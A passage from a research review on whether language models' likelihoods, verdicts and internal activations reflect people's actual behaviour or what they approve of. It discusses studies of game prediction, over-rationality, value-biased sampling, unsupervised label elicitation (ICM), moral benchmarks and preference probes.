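Shapira and colleagues attribute their results to a normative bias. Annotators reward answers that are cooperative, fair and socially appropriate, so post-training makes such answers more probable and bluffing and retaliation less probable, although people often bluff and retaliate. This shift should improve predictions of what people do when they behave much as a norm recommends, and worsen them when people are reacting to how someone has treated them.

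If this is right, a base model's likelihoods reflect what people do, and post-training moves them towards what people approve of. Some of the evidence fits this account. Post-trained models won in some settings, whereas they should have lost in all of them if post-training had simply damaged them. The pattern also appears within single games. In the first round, before the players have any history, post-trained models won 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion. From the second round onwards they lost 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8. However, only the first-round lead in bargaining is larger than chance would often produce.

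The weak point in this explanation is the meaning of "normative". Shapira and colleagues measured it as closeness to the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, both players defect at the equilibrium. Annotators who reward cooperation and fairness would presumably push a model towards cooperation, and *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) did find that language models are more inclined to cooperate than people are. So a model that moves towards the equilibrium in such a game moves away from what the explanation says annotators approve of.

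The measurement also can't separate a bias from better prediction. People's choices in the one-shot games had a correlation of 0.62 with the equilibrium, so a model that got better at predicting people would tend to move closer to the equilibrium even without a bias. Post-trained models averaged 0.41 and base models 0.28, so both were less equilibrium-like than the people they were predicting. Noise in the models' predictions could hide a bias, but the figures don't show one. A better test would be to ask a separate group of people what the players ought to do, then check whether post-trained models err in that direction.

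A more mundane explanation is that base models are better at continuing patterns. Someone who has bought from a seller six times in a row will probably buy again, and a model trained only to continue text may continue such a streak more readily than one trained to give good answers. This would explain why the base models' advantage appears only once a game has some history. But in persuasion, base models won 14.5 to 1 when the seller knew the product's quality and only 2.3 to 1 when the seller didn't, which counts against this explanation because both versions contain streaks. Shapira and colleagues leave open which feature of repeated play matters.

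A third possibility is that post-trained models give nearly all their probability to one answer, regardless of the information they have about the alternatives. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of 200 attempts. When they told it to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A every time. But when they asked it to write down the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%.

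Jang and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of three models on five tasks of this kind. They measured error by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn the model's distribution into the right one. After post-training, the average error rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. By public accounts, Mistral's developers had trained it on demonstrations without reinforcement learning from human preferences, so annotators' approval can't be the whole cause. In OLMo 2, a model whose developers released every stage of training, the error grew at each stage after pretraining. Extra pretraining on code did not increase the error in Qwen2.5.

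Such a collapse could produce much of what Shapira and colleagues found. A model that gives "accept" nearly all the probability, whatever has happened in the game, will have a correlation near zero with people's decisions, as many post-trained models did in bargaining. In a one-shot game, a collapsed model can still do well if it favours the option most people choose. But collapse alone doesn't explain why the post-trained version of Llama 3 70B had a correlation of −0.36 in bargaining, which means it tended to give "accept" a higher probability when people refused. Researchers could test how much collapse matters by asking the post-trained models to state what percentage of people would accept each offer. Shapira and colleagues asked models to predict a participant's decision, but they read the answer from the probability of a single word.

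Annotators may also contribute to the collapse without approving of anything in particular. *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique meant to make AI responses less boring*, an article in The Decoder, describes an analysis of 6,874 pairs of responses in which raters consistently preferred familiar, typical answers, the ones to which base models assigned the highest probability. Training on such choices would make common answers still more common. This bias towards typical answers would look like a bias towards approved ones wherever the typical answer is also the one people approve of.

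These results matter for the endogenous reward because Li and colleagues used the logits of the post-trained Qwen2.5 7B, which had the largest error of the three post-trained models. Such a model may be able to estimate how common a response is without giving it a matching probability. Jang and colleagues found the same with real opinions. On 100 questions from American surveys, pooling the answers GPT-4o gave in the roles of 100 different people produced an error of 0.46, while asking it once for the overall distribution produced an error of 0.22.

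### Predicting gambles and explaining choices

Several researchers have tested whether language models expect people to choose the option with the highest expected value, a standard economists use for good choices. A gamble's expected value is the sum of its prizes, each multiplied by its probability. A 50% chance of $12 has an expected value of $6, so a person who follows the standard prefers it to a certain $5, though many people would take the $5.

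*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' predictions of 9,831 such choices with people's actual choices, taken from a large existing dataset. People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the rule of always taking the higher expected value. When GPT-4o reasoned in writing before it answered, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with that rule and only 0.61 with what people chose. Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, and those predictions were less rational and closer to the human choices.

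The model's excess rationality depended on written reasoning. When GPT-4 Turbo answered without reasoning first, its correlation with the expected-value rule was 0.41, below the human figure, and its correlation with human choices was 0.60. It sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities altogether. With reasoning, the two correlations rose to 0.93 and 0.64. So reasoning made the model slightly better at ranking the problems by how people would choose, but it also brought the model's predictions much closer to the expected-value rule.

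The effect of reasoning before answering helps to reconcile Liu's results with the lotteries in Shapira's study, where post-trained models predicted people better than base models did. Shapira and colleagues read the probability of the next word, so the models couldn't reason first. Without reasoning, Liu's models weren't over-rational either. A model asked what people commonly do would probably give a more idealised answer if it reasoned first.

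Liu and colleagues tested only post-trained models (Llama 3 in two sizes, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o). They say the developers aligned all of these models with human preferences. Without a base model for comparison, the experiment can't show whether the assumption of rationality comes from the corpus or from later training. Liu and colleagues suggest it could come from the corpus because books, articles and blog posts are edited to remove mistakes.

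Their second experiment suggests another. They showed the models pairs of choices that a person had made among bags of sweets and asked which choice was stronger evidence that the person liked a particular sweet. For example, picking one sweet over two others together is stronger evidence than taking the only sweet on offer. GPT-4o's ranking of the 47 choices had a correlation of 0.97 with the ranking people gave in an earlier experiment, which in turn had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from a model that assumes noisy but rational choice. When the items were electric shocks and people had to choose the least bad option, GPT-4o's ranking was closer to people's (0.87) than to the rational model's (0.74).

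So people act less rationally than they assume others do. If writers explain each other's conduct on that assumption, a corpus will contain sensible motives for much behaviour that had none, and a model could learn an idealised picture of people from imitation alone. The rational model in this experiment uses the same exponential formula as the Boltzmann-rational agent in Li's derivation. A language model that infers what people want from what they did is therefore likely to repeat the assumption that causes errors in inverse reinforcement learning when people are biased. Comparing its inferences with those of human judges won't reveal the error, because the judges make the same assumption.

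Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) complicate the claim that language models are too rational in *Behavioral Economics of AI*. They gave twelve models from four families the questions psychologists use to show that people are biased. In the first question of one pair, you receive $1,000 and then choose between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, you receive $2,000 and then choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. The final sums are the same, but most people take the certain option in the first question and gamble in the second.

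On questions about preferences like these, larger and newer models answered more like people. Claude 3 Opus gave the human answer to four of six questions, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three and the older Claude 2 to one. On questions about beliefs, such as how to revise an estimate given new evidence, larger and newer models answered less like people. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly and Gemini 1.0 Pro only two. Bini and colleagues conjecture that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes the models' preferences more human, which is nearly the opposite of Shapira's explanation. They had no base models, so they couldn't test the conjecture.

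Bini's study uses different questions from Liu's and mostly asks for the models' own choices, so it isn't a replication. Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, which much stronger ones have since replaced. If the trends continued, current models would be even better at reasoning about probabilities, but it is hard to guess whether that would make them better or worse at predicting people who reason about probabilities less well.

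Expected value is also a poor measure of what people would endorse. Someone who takes a certain $5 over a 50% chance of $12 may understand that the gamble has the higher expected value and still be glad of her choice. Liu's results show that some models depart from people's choices in the direction of a theory, but nobody asked the participants whether they accepted it.

### Samples that lean towards an ideal

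Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues suspected that when a language model gives a typical amount of something, its answer mixes how much there is with how much there ought to be. In *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2025), which grew out of their draft *Exploring Value Biases* (2024), they looked for signs of approval in the models' samples.

The idea comes from research on people. Bear and Knobe (2017), in *Normality*, asked 92 people about 20 quantities, such as hours of television watched in a day. One group estimated the average, another gave the ideal and a third said what was normal. People put the average at about four hours of television and the normal amount at about three. For 75% of the quantities, the normal amount was on the ideal side of the average, and for 70% it was between the average and the ideal. In a statistical model fitted to the logarithms of the answers, the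 average had about twice the weight of the ideal (0.70 against 0.33).

To see whether a language model does the same with a new concept, Sivaprasad and colleagues invented a hobby called "glubbing", so that the corpus couldn't supply an average or an ideal. They gave GPT-4 a list of 100 people's weekly glubbing hours, averaging about 45. In one version, doctors recommended glubbing and people with more hours got better grades. In another, glubbing was harmful and people with more hours got worse grades. A control version had no grades. The researchers asked GPT-4 for the average or for the first number that came to mind.

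| Glubbing is | Reported average | First number to mind |
|---|---|---|
| Good for you | 44.9 | 46.7 |
| Bad for you | 45.0 | 36.5 |
| Neither | 45.0 | 45.0 |

GPT-4 reported the average accurately each time, but its samples shifted towards the ideal, by almost two hours when glubbing was good and by more than eight hours when it was bad. Only the description of the hobby had changed, so the values caused the shift. It's less clear that the shift would occur in ordinary use, because much of the prompt was about whether glubbing was healthy, and "the first number that comes to mind" could mean a typical number or a sensible one.

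The second experiment used 500 real concepts. In separate conversations, the researchers asked for the average, the ideal and a sample, which they requested without mentioning either (for example, "the number of hours of TV a person watches in a day"). After they removed the concepts that didn't work or where the average and the ideal were equal, 304 of GPT-4's 444 samples were on the ideal side of the average it reported. Random errors would have put about half of them there.

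They ran the same test on base models, which makes the study especially useful here. The table gives the percentage of samples on the ideal side.

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.9% | 60.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 61.3% | 64.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.8% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 72.6% | 77.7% |

All the base models except the smallest leaned towards the ideal by more than chance would explain. Post-training strengthened the lean in every pair, and larger models mostly leaned more. If the result holds, imitating a corpus is enough to shift a model's samples somewhat towards an ideal, so response likelihood isn't purely descriptive. This is the best evidence in these studies that a base model's likelihoods reflect some approval.

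There are reasons to be careful with this comparison. The figures for Claude, Mixtral and Mistral are almost identical to those for three of the Llama models, including the significance levels, and the paper doesn't explain why. The measure can also easily mislead. In the 2024 draft, GPT-4 had to enter the first number that came to mind, and its answers for calories in a day averaged 3.7. The reported average was 2,400 and the ideal was 2,000, so a meaningless answer counted as a lean towards the ideal. The later prompt asks for the quantity directly, which should avoid most such answers.

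A more general problem is that many of these quantities are skewed. Suppose that nine people tell two lies a week and a tenth tells 22. The average is four, but nine of the ten people are below it, and the ideal is presumably zero. A model that picked one of these people at random and gave their number would be on the ideal side of the average 90% of the time, even though ideals played no part in the choice. Many bad habits are distributed this way, with most people doing a little and a few doing a lot. The glubbing experiment is less vulnerable to this problem because its control version showed no shift.

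The baseline is also the model's own reported average, which Sivaprasad and colleagues didn't check against real statistics for most concepts. If the model overstates how much television people watch, a sample below its stated average could be more accurate than that average. Jang found that models describe distributions better than they sample from them, which is somewhat reassuring, but those tests covered survey opinions and distributions given in the prompt.

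The model's ideal may also differ from people's. Sivaprasad and colleagues compared how strongly the ideal influenced GPT-4's answers and people's answers on the same concepts, and found almost no correlation (−0.02). They conclude that the model's values don't match those of humans. This slightly overstates the result, because two people can share an ideal but differ in how much it influences them. Still, a developer who used these samples as a reward would be relying on the influence of an ideal that nobody had compared closely with what people endorse.

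In one of their tests, a model in the role of a doctor estimated how many weeks patients with given symptoms would need to recover. In 26 of 35 cases, its answer lay on the ideal side of the average it reported, usually the shorter side. A hospital planning its beds needs to know how long patients actually take to recover, so an answer pulled towards the recovery time people would like is wrong.

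### Why a corpus is not a record of behaviour

Even a model that described its corpus perfectly would describe only what people write. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, used the term "reporting bias" for the discrepancy between how often things happen and how often people write about them. They questioned the assumption, then common among researchers who extracted facts from text, that the two frequencies roughly match. A main cause of the discrepancy is that people don't bother to state the obvious. For example, everybody breathes all day, but writers mention breathing mostly when someone is out of breath.

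Lecture slides by Rudinger (2017) report that KNEXT, a program that collected general knowledge from text, found 107 pieces of evidence that the earth revolves around the sun and 50 that the sun revolves around the earth. The more frequent claim is the correct one, but a ratio of about two to one greatly understates how much more widely people believe it. Some of the 50 may well come from sentences about what people used to think. A reward computed from these counts with Li's formula would give the true claim only a 0.68 probability of being preferred.

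Ordinary kindness may also be scarce in text because people seldom think it worth writing down, while betrayals are common in novels and newspapers. A reward based on frequency would then undervalue conduct that is both common and approved. This bias may be partly correctable, since text implies much that it doesn't state. From "The man put his hands in his pockets", KNEXT could infer that a person may have hands. A good language model presumably makes many such inferences, which may be partly why base models can predict moves in games at all.

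Writers also repeat mistakes. In 2021, Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions, for example about what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. This made sense because the models were trained to imitate text, and better imitators reproduce popular errors more reliably.

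TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical interest. Developers train models to avoid such errors, the questions have been public for years, and in 2025 its makers revised the multiple-choice version because a test-taker could often find the right option without knowing the answer. A high score today is therefore weak evidence about what imitation alone produces. (Researchers have also used the questions to test whether a model can pick out true answers without labels.)

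The original result is still a clear case of likely text differing from what people would endorse on reflection. Someone who writes that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis believes it and would presumably take it back on learning otherwise, so no conflict of values is involved. Flattery is harder to classify, because someone who praises a friend's bad poem usually knows that it is bad.

### What predicting choices can show

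A model that predicts people's decisions well has learned something about conduct, which supports the descriptive reading of response likelihood. The support is limited because these studies measure success by correlation, which depends only on whether the model's probabilities rise and fall with people's choices. Suppose that people accept one offer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and that a model gives 51% and 49%. The correlation is perfect. But the endogenous reward uses the logarithms of the probabilities, and the gap between accepting and refusing the first offer would be 0.04 instead of 2.2. Li's theorem assumes that the probabilities themselves are accurate, which is a much stricter test than any base model passed in the games.

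The games also offer only two or three one-word answers, so they don't test how length and wording affect the likelihood of a full reply.

None of this evidence directly shows what people approve of. A player who angrily refuses an insulting offer in the bargaining game loses money, and the next day she may regret refusing or be proud of it. Her recorded decision is the same either way, and a model earns the same credit for predicting it. Predicting choices poorly is also no evidence that a model represents what people approve of, because only some wrong predictions about what people do resemble what they endorse.

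To learn whether a reward tracks what people choose or what they endorse, researchers would have to ask the people who made the choices what they endorse, and then concentrate on the cases where the two differ. Suppose a friend has to respond to something awkward in 100 situations, and in 80 of them the most common response is also the one most people endorse on reflection. A reward that always favoured the most common response would match their considered approval 80% of the time, but only because of that overlap. In the other 20 situations it would be wrong every time, and a reward that tracked approval would be right. With a base model, researchers could run this test on both response likelihood and verdict probability. If response likelihood matched what the friends did and verdict probability matched what they endorsed, that would be good evidence that a corpus holds both kinds of information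 and that the question put to the model determines which kind its probabilities reflect.

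## Reading approval out of pretrained models

If a corpus holds information about what people approve of as well as what they do, the simplest way to extract it is to ask a model trained on that corpus for a verdict. Garg, Singh and colleagues did this with base and post-trained models in *IPO* (2025). They asked about each of two answers separately, for example whether it was helpful and correct, and checked whether the model gave the better answer a higher probability of a favorable verdict.

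Base models did badly at judging ordinary conversation. On the chat pairs in the RM-Bench benchmark, six base models chose the better answer between 40% and 58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. On an easy set of chat pairs from another benchmark, RewardBench, a trained reward model was right 93% of the time, but five of the six base models did worse than guessing. Their judgment of code was sometimes much more accurate. The base version of Qwen2.5 7B picked the better program in 83% to 89% of pairs, depending on the programming language. Even these results needed some labels, because Garg and colleagues chose the wording of their questions by testing candidates on small labelled samples.

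A base model's verdict probability can therefore be nearly useless as a measure of approval. Either the model has learned little about which answers people like, or the question doesn't elicit what it has learned. The second explanation is plausible because a base model only continues text, and almost anything could follow "Answer just Yes/No" on a web page.

### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method for getting better verdicts from a base model without human labels. ICM starts from a large set of claims, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and searches for "True" and "False" labels that fit together.

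The score for a set of labels $D$ has two parts. For mutual predictability, the method hides one label $y_i$, shows the model its claim $x_i$ together with all the other labelled claims, and measures how probable the model finds the hidden label. It does this for every label and adds up the logarithms:

$$\mathcal{P}(D)=\sum_i\log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\ D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)$$

This is high when the labels follow a single idea that the model can pick up from the examples. The other part, logical consistency, counts contradictions $\mathcal{I}(D)$, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The overall score is

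$$U(D)=\alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D)-\mathcal{I}(D)$$

where the weight $\alpha$ (unrelated to the $\alpha$ in the endogenous reward) is usually 50.

This example uses four claims about replies to the friend's poem: kind honesty is better than flattery, flattery is better than kind honesty, kind honesty is better than cruelty, and cruelty is better than kind honesty. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice. With invented probabilities, three ways of labelling the claims score as follows.

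| Labels, in that order | Probability of each label given the rest | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, False, True, False | 0.90 | 0 | −21 |
| True, False, False, True | 0.50 | 0 | −139 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | 4 | −14 |

The top row scores higher than the middle one because a single idea, that kind honesty is best, explains all its labels. But the bottom row scores higher than both because "always True" is very easy to predict. Wen and colleagues ran into this problem. Maximising the score still left many contradictions, so their search also repairs contradictions directly.

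The search begins with a few claims, often eight, with random labels. It then picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradiction by trying the consistent combinations and keeping the best. If the score rises, the new labels stay. If it falls, they stay with probability $\exp(\Delta/T)$, where $\Delta$ is the (negative) change in score and the "temperature" $T$ starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on. A change that lowers the score by five points is kept 61% of the time at the first step and about 2% of the time at the thousandth. Early mistakes are therefore easy to undo, and the labels gradually settle. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model on the labels it has produced.

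Swapping "True" and "False" throughout creates no contradictions, so a search based on consistency alone could be expected to end with every label reversed about half the time. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same symmetry between a person's reward and its negative. ICM avoids this problem because the claims are in ordinary language, and a model that has learned what "more helpful" means assigns "True" a higher probability after the claims that fit. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy on a set of factual questions dropped only moderately. An older method, contrast-consistent search, uses only logical consistency to find a direction in a model's activations. It doesn't determine which end of that direction means "true", so Wen and colleagues reported whichever end gave the higher accuracy.

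### What the labels agree with

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on base versions of Llama 3.1 with three tasks: judging solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), judging answers to TruthfulQA questions, and judging which of two responses to a request is more helpful and harmless (Alpaca). The table gives the percentage of correct judgements.

| Task | Base model asked directly | Trained on ICM labels | Trained on human or reference labels |
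|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 60 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca | 50 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

The Alpaca result bears most directly on approval. Even with a carefully designed prompt, the base model did no better than chance. With ICM it reached 68.0% without being told which responses people preferred, while contrast-consistent search reached only 53% on the same task. The researchers found their results hard to believe, so they repeated the experiment using a file with the labels deleted, and one of them replicated it on another model with separate code.

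ICM's lead over human labels is less impressive than it looks, because the human training labels came from one annotator per pair, while the test labels were the majority choice of four. A model that has read the writing of millions of people could easily predict a majority better than one trained on individual annotators' choices, which include mistakes and personal quirks. This makes ICM a good way to reduce noise, but its lead doesn't show that its labels are closer to what people would endorse on reflection.

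The errors in ICM's labels also differ from random ones. When Wen and colleagues randomly corrupted correct labels until they were only as accurate as ICM's, the model learned less from them than from ICM's labels. They suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's understanding of the task. If so, the model has a fairly coherent idea of a helpful and harmless response, which matches the raters' majority view about two-thirds of the time and differs from it in a consistent way. Another base model may have a somewhat different idea.

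To find the method's limits, the researchers tested it on an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. They built pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun", counted that one as better, and asked the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. Nothing in the corpus connects a poem's quality with the sun, and ICM can only find ideas that are already prominent in the model. This failure is reasonable, but it matters for considered approval, which belongs to particular people. If a poet has decided after careful thought that she wants only brutal criticism, ICM has no way to find that out.

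Wen and colleagues also trained a full assistant without human labels. They used a pretrained Claude Sonnet 4 to label 5,000 pairs of responses by which was more "helpful, harmless, and honest", trained a reward model on those labels, and used it for reinforcement learning. They then compared this assistant with one trained in the same way on human labels. A third reward model, the one Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4, gave the two assistants about equal scores on average. The assistant trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. These results show only how the assistants compare under that model's scoring. When the researchers tested the two reward models used in training, the one trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average.

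In all these experiments the reward comes from verdicts on responses, not from how probable the model found the responses, so ICM's success doesn't support rewarding responses for being likely. People still chose the criterion. A developer could replace "helpful, harmless, and honest" with any other standard the model understands, and Wen and colleagues say people would need to check that the model interprets it as intended.

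### Moral judgements in base models

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* that language models need explicit moral teaching. They assembled the Commonsense Norm Bank, 1.7 million crowdworkers' judgements about everyday situations ("helping a friend spread fake news" is bad), and trained a model called Delphi on it. Delphi predicted 92.8% of unseen judgements correctly, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, which had learned mostly from web text.

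Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied ICM to four base models to test how much of this the models had already learned. ICM correctly labelled at least 81% of 2,024 judgements from the Norm Bank with every model. The smallest Llama model had scored barely above chance when prompted directly. GPT-3's low score now looks like weak evidence that web text contains little moral information, although the newer models may have learned more than GPT-3 did and were tested on a different sample.

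They also used the ETHICS benchmark, which groups its scenarios by moral framework. ICM did best on "commonsense" morality, such as whether it was wrong to feed a neighbour's dog expired meat, where it raised accuracy from 65% to 86% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 67% to 96% for Mistral 7B. On questions of justice and duty, Llama's accuracy rose from about 58% to 80%. On "utilitarian" questions, accuracy rose only from 52% to 60% for Llama and from 49% to 60% for Mistral.

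Alizadeh and colleagues think the utilitarian questions are hard because they require weighing consequences for several people. Their own example suggests that the answers may also depend on who labelled them. The question is whether an afternoon of hide-and-seek is more pleasant when your little brother giggles each time you catch him or when he gets tired enough to nap without whining. A tired parent and a devoted older sister might reasonably disagree, and the model couldn't work out from moral knowledge alone which of them wrote the label.

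The high commonsense scores may also come partly from memorization. The longer scenarios in that part of the benchmark come from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong, and a model could have been trained on those threads, votes included. The forum is a good example of a corpus that contains both conduct and verdicts on it.

### "Have the right" and "should have the right"

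Alizadeh and colleagues borrowed another test from the Delphi project. It combines 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 claims, such as "homeless people have the right to own property". An answer counts as an error if it goes against the right. Base models made errors on 11.97% of the claims and post-trained models on 9.85%, while ICM's labels were wrong on 4.1%. Every model made considerably fewer errors when they changed "have the right" to "should have the right", which they take to suggest that the models have learned people's aspirations.

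The two wordings differ in meaning. "People from North Korea have the right to leave any country" could be a claim about how North Korea treats its citizens, which is false, or a moral claim, which most readers would accept. The version with "should" is clearly moral. A model that answers "False" to the first and "True" to the second can be right both times, so some of the errors in the original test may accurately describe an unjust world. On this reading, the same model represents both how the world is and how it should be, and its answer reflects one or the other depending on a single word. A reward based on the model's verdict would then be just as sensitive to wording.

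A tendency to answer "True" could also explain the result. Seven of the 38 original statements describe violations, such as "are held in slavery or servitude", so the expected answer is "False". In the reworded test, these become statements such as "should not be held in slavery or servitude", and the expected answer is "True", as it is for all the others. A model that answered "True" to everything would make errors on 18% of the original claims and none of the reworded ones. Base models made errors on only 12% of the original claims, so a tendency to agree could produce the whole effect. Adding some bad aspirations to the test, such as "homeless people should be held in slavery", would show whether it does.

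ICM's low error rate on this test is also open to interpretation. The method looks for one idea that explains all the labels, so it may reduce a mixture of facts and ideals to the single rule "affirm every right". That would improve the score but make the model worse at describing North Korea.

### What probes can read

Researchers can also train a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's internal activations instead of using its answers. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) ran preferred and rejected responses through pretrained models and versions with later preference training, then trained probes to tell the responses apart. Each cell below gives the probe's accuracy on new pairs, first for the pretrained model and then for the preference-trained one.

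| Dataset | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 58.2 / 57.7 | 61.5 / 61.0 | 57.7 / 59.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 62.6 / 62.8 | 60.2 / 62.3 | 62.1 / 60.0 |
| Nectar | 77.7 / 79.4 | 79.0 / 80.4 | 75.3 / 76.3 |

The two versions of a model never differ by more than about two points, so most of what the probes detect is already there before preference training. Memorised labels don't explain this, because a probe on Llama 2 reached 78.3% on Nectar, a dataset released four months after the model.

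Probe accuracy depends far more on the choice of dataset than on preference training. In HH-RLHF, people chose between two endings to a conversation with an assistant. In Nectar, GPT-4 ranked the responses. The Nectar accuracies are the highest in the table, but they are the least informative about what people approve of because they measure how well a probe predicts GPT-4's rankings.

Preference training did make a difference for PRISM, a dataset of choices by people from many countries. The average activations for preferred and rejected responses differed clearly in pretrained models, but much less or not at all in the post-trained versions. Galatolo and Beloucif infer that aligning a model with one set of preferences makes it a poor guide to others. A base model may therefore be better for finding a minority's preferences, but training the probe would require a few hundred of that minority's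 choices.

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) found larger effects that depended on the training method. Two methods made preferences easier for a probe to read, while DPO and one other made them harder to read in two of the three model families. The starting models were mostly post-trained, so these results are weak evidence about what pretraining provides.

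It is easy to get inflated numbers from probes. In April 2026, Kirin reported that a small network could pick the preferred reply in HH-RLHF 95.2% of the time from the activations of Ouro, a "looped" model that runs its layers four times for each token. A simpler linear probe reached 84.5%. The corrected version from November, Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, puts these figures at 64.7% and about 61%. Three controls account for the changes:

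- **Scoring both orders.** The network had learned to favour whichever reply came first, and the original test always put the preferred reply first. Under that test it scored 94.9%, and with the order reversed it scored 19.2%.
- **Splitting by pair.** Each pair of replies had supplied two examples for the linear probe, one the exact negative of the other. A random split often put one in the training data and its mirror image in the test.
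- **Keeping the end of the text.** An intermediate correction had cut long conversations off at 384 tokens. In 615 of 8,000 pairs this removed the only part that differed, and the probe got the blame. Its accuracy came out four to five points too low.

The corrected figures are still higher than those for simple rules, such as choosing the longer reply, which was right 51.8% of the time. They agree well with Galatolo and Beloucif's results for HH-RLHF. Sinha and colleagues trained their probes on mirrored examples like Kirin's, so their accuracies also depend on splitting the data by pair.

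Moral categories are harder to read than a simple preference. In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) scored each of about 16,000 actions on ten moral categories, such as care, harm, fairness and cheating. They then tried to recover the scores from the activations of 23 models. The best result, from a post-trained model, explained 26% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.26$), though base and post-trained versions generally gave similar results.

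This is compatible with ICM's 81% on the Norm Bank, because deciding whether an action is acceptable is much easier than reproducing ten graded scores. Each score also came from a single annotator, so some of the missing 74% probably comes from that person's idiosyncrasies, which no model could predict.

### From readable to rewarded

Even if a base model's activations hold information about approval, its likelihoods may not reward approved responses, partly because of the order in which a language model computes things. It works through a text from left to right and predicts each token from the activations at earlier positions. When Galatolo and Beloucif label new pairs, their probe reads the activations at the last token of a response. By then the model has already computed every probability that makes up the response's likelihood, so whatever it represents at that point can affect only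 its predictions about what comes next.

Next-token training favors models that register how people would take a reply, because this helps predict the text that follows it. After someone tells a poet "It's wonderful", a story might continue with the poet's delight or with the narrator's remark about cowardly friends. A "Yes" after "Was that a good thing to say?" is another such reaction. The probability of that "Yes" can therefore draw on information that arises only after the model has read the reply, too late to affect the likelihood it assigned to the reply itself.

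The model may also have some of this information before it replies, but having it isn't the same as using it. Apart from a rescaling step, a model computes the logit of each token $v$ by combining its final activations $h$ with a fixed list of weights $u_v$. A linear probe combines activations with its own weights $w$:

$$\text{logit}_v=u_v\cdot h\qquad\text{probe score}=w\cdot h$$

Even if the probe reads these same final activations, a change in them can alter its score without altering any logit. Most probes read the middle layers, and later layers can discard the information a probe finds there. A model could therefore give flattery a probability of 0.70 and honesty 0.25, just as its corpus does, while a probe on it always ranks honesty higher. Kirin makes the general point that a model doesn't necessarily use the information a probe can decode from it.

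Galatolo and Beloucif found a real gap of this kind, though it was between probes and the models' own verdicts. When five post-trained models judged the pairs in HH-RLHF, they were right 47% to 51% of the time, while probes were right 57% to 62% of the time. But on Nectar, the two largest models' verdicts were right 85% and 90% of the time, better than any probe. Whether a model's output reflects the information in its activations evidently varies from task to task.

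Imitation can fail to separate approved behaviour from common behaviour. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), AI agents joined groups that enforced an invented rule. The agents copied the members' irrelevant habits along with the rule, even when copying carried a penalty.

Researchers could test whether this information affects response likelihood by shifting a base model's activations along the probe's direction just before it replies to the poet, then checking whether honest replies become more probable. An easier option is to add a probe when comparing response likelihood and verdict probability on cases where common and approved responses differ.

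### What the correct answers measure

An accuracy of 68% or 81% measures agreement with a particular set of labels. In Alpaca, each label is the majority choice of four raters, whose quick choices fall short of considered approval. For its short scenarios, ETHICS kept only those on which most annotators agreed, for example four out of five. A model that does well on them predicts verdicts that people share and reach easily. This filter is most likely to remove harder cases, where reflection might change someone's mind.

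Probes on HH-RLHF may be further from the best possible result than Galatolo and Beloucif suggest. They argue that the probes are close to the limit because two annotators agree on only about 63% of pairs. If every pair split people roughly 75 to 25, two annotators would agree 63% of the time, but a perfect predictor of the majority's choice would match a single annotator 75% of the time. If people instead agreed completely on a quarter of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, the limit would be about 63%. The true limit lies somewhere in this range, so the probes could be missing a good deal of what annotators have in common.

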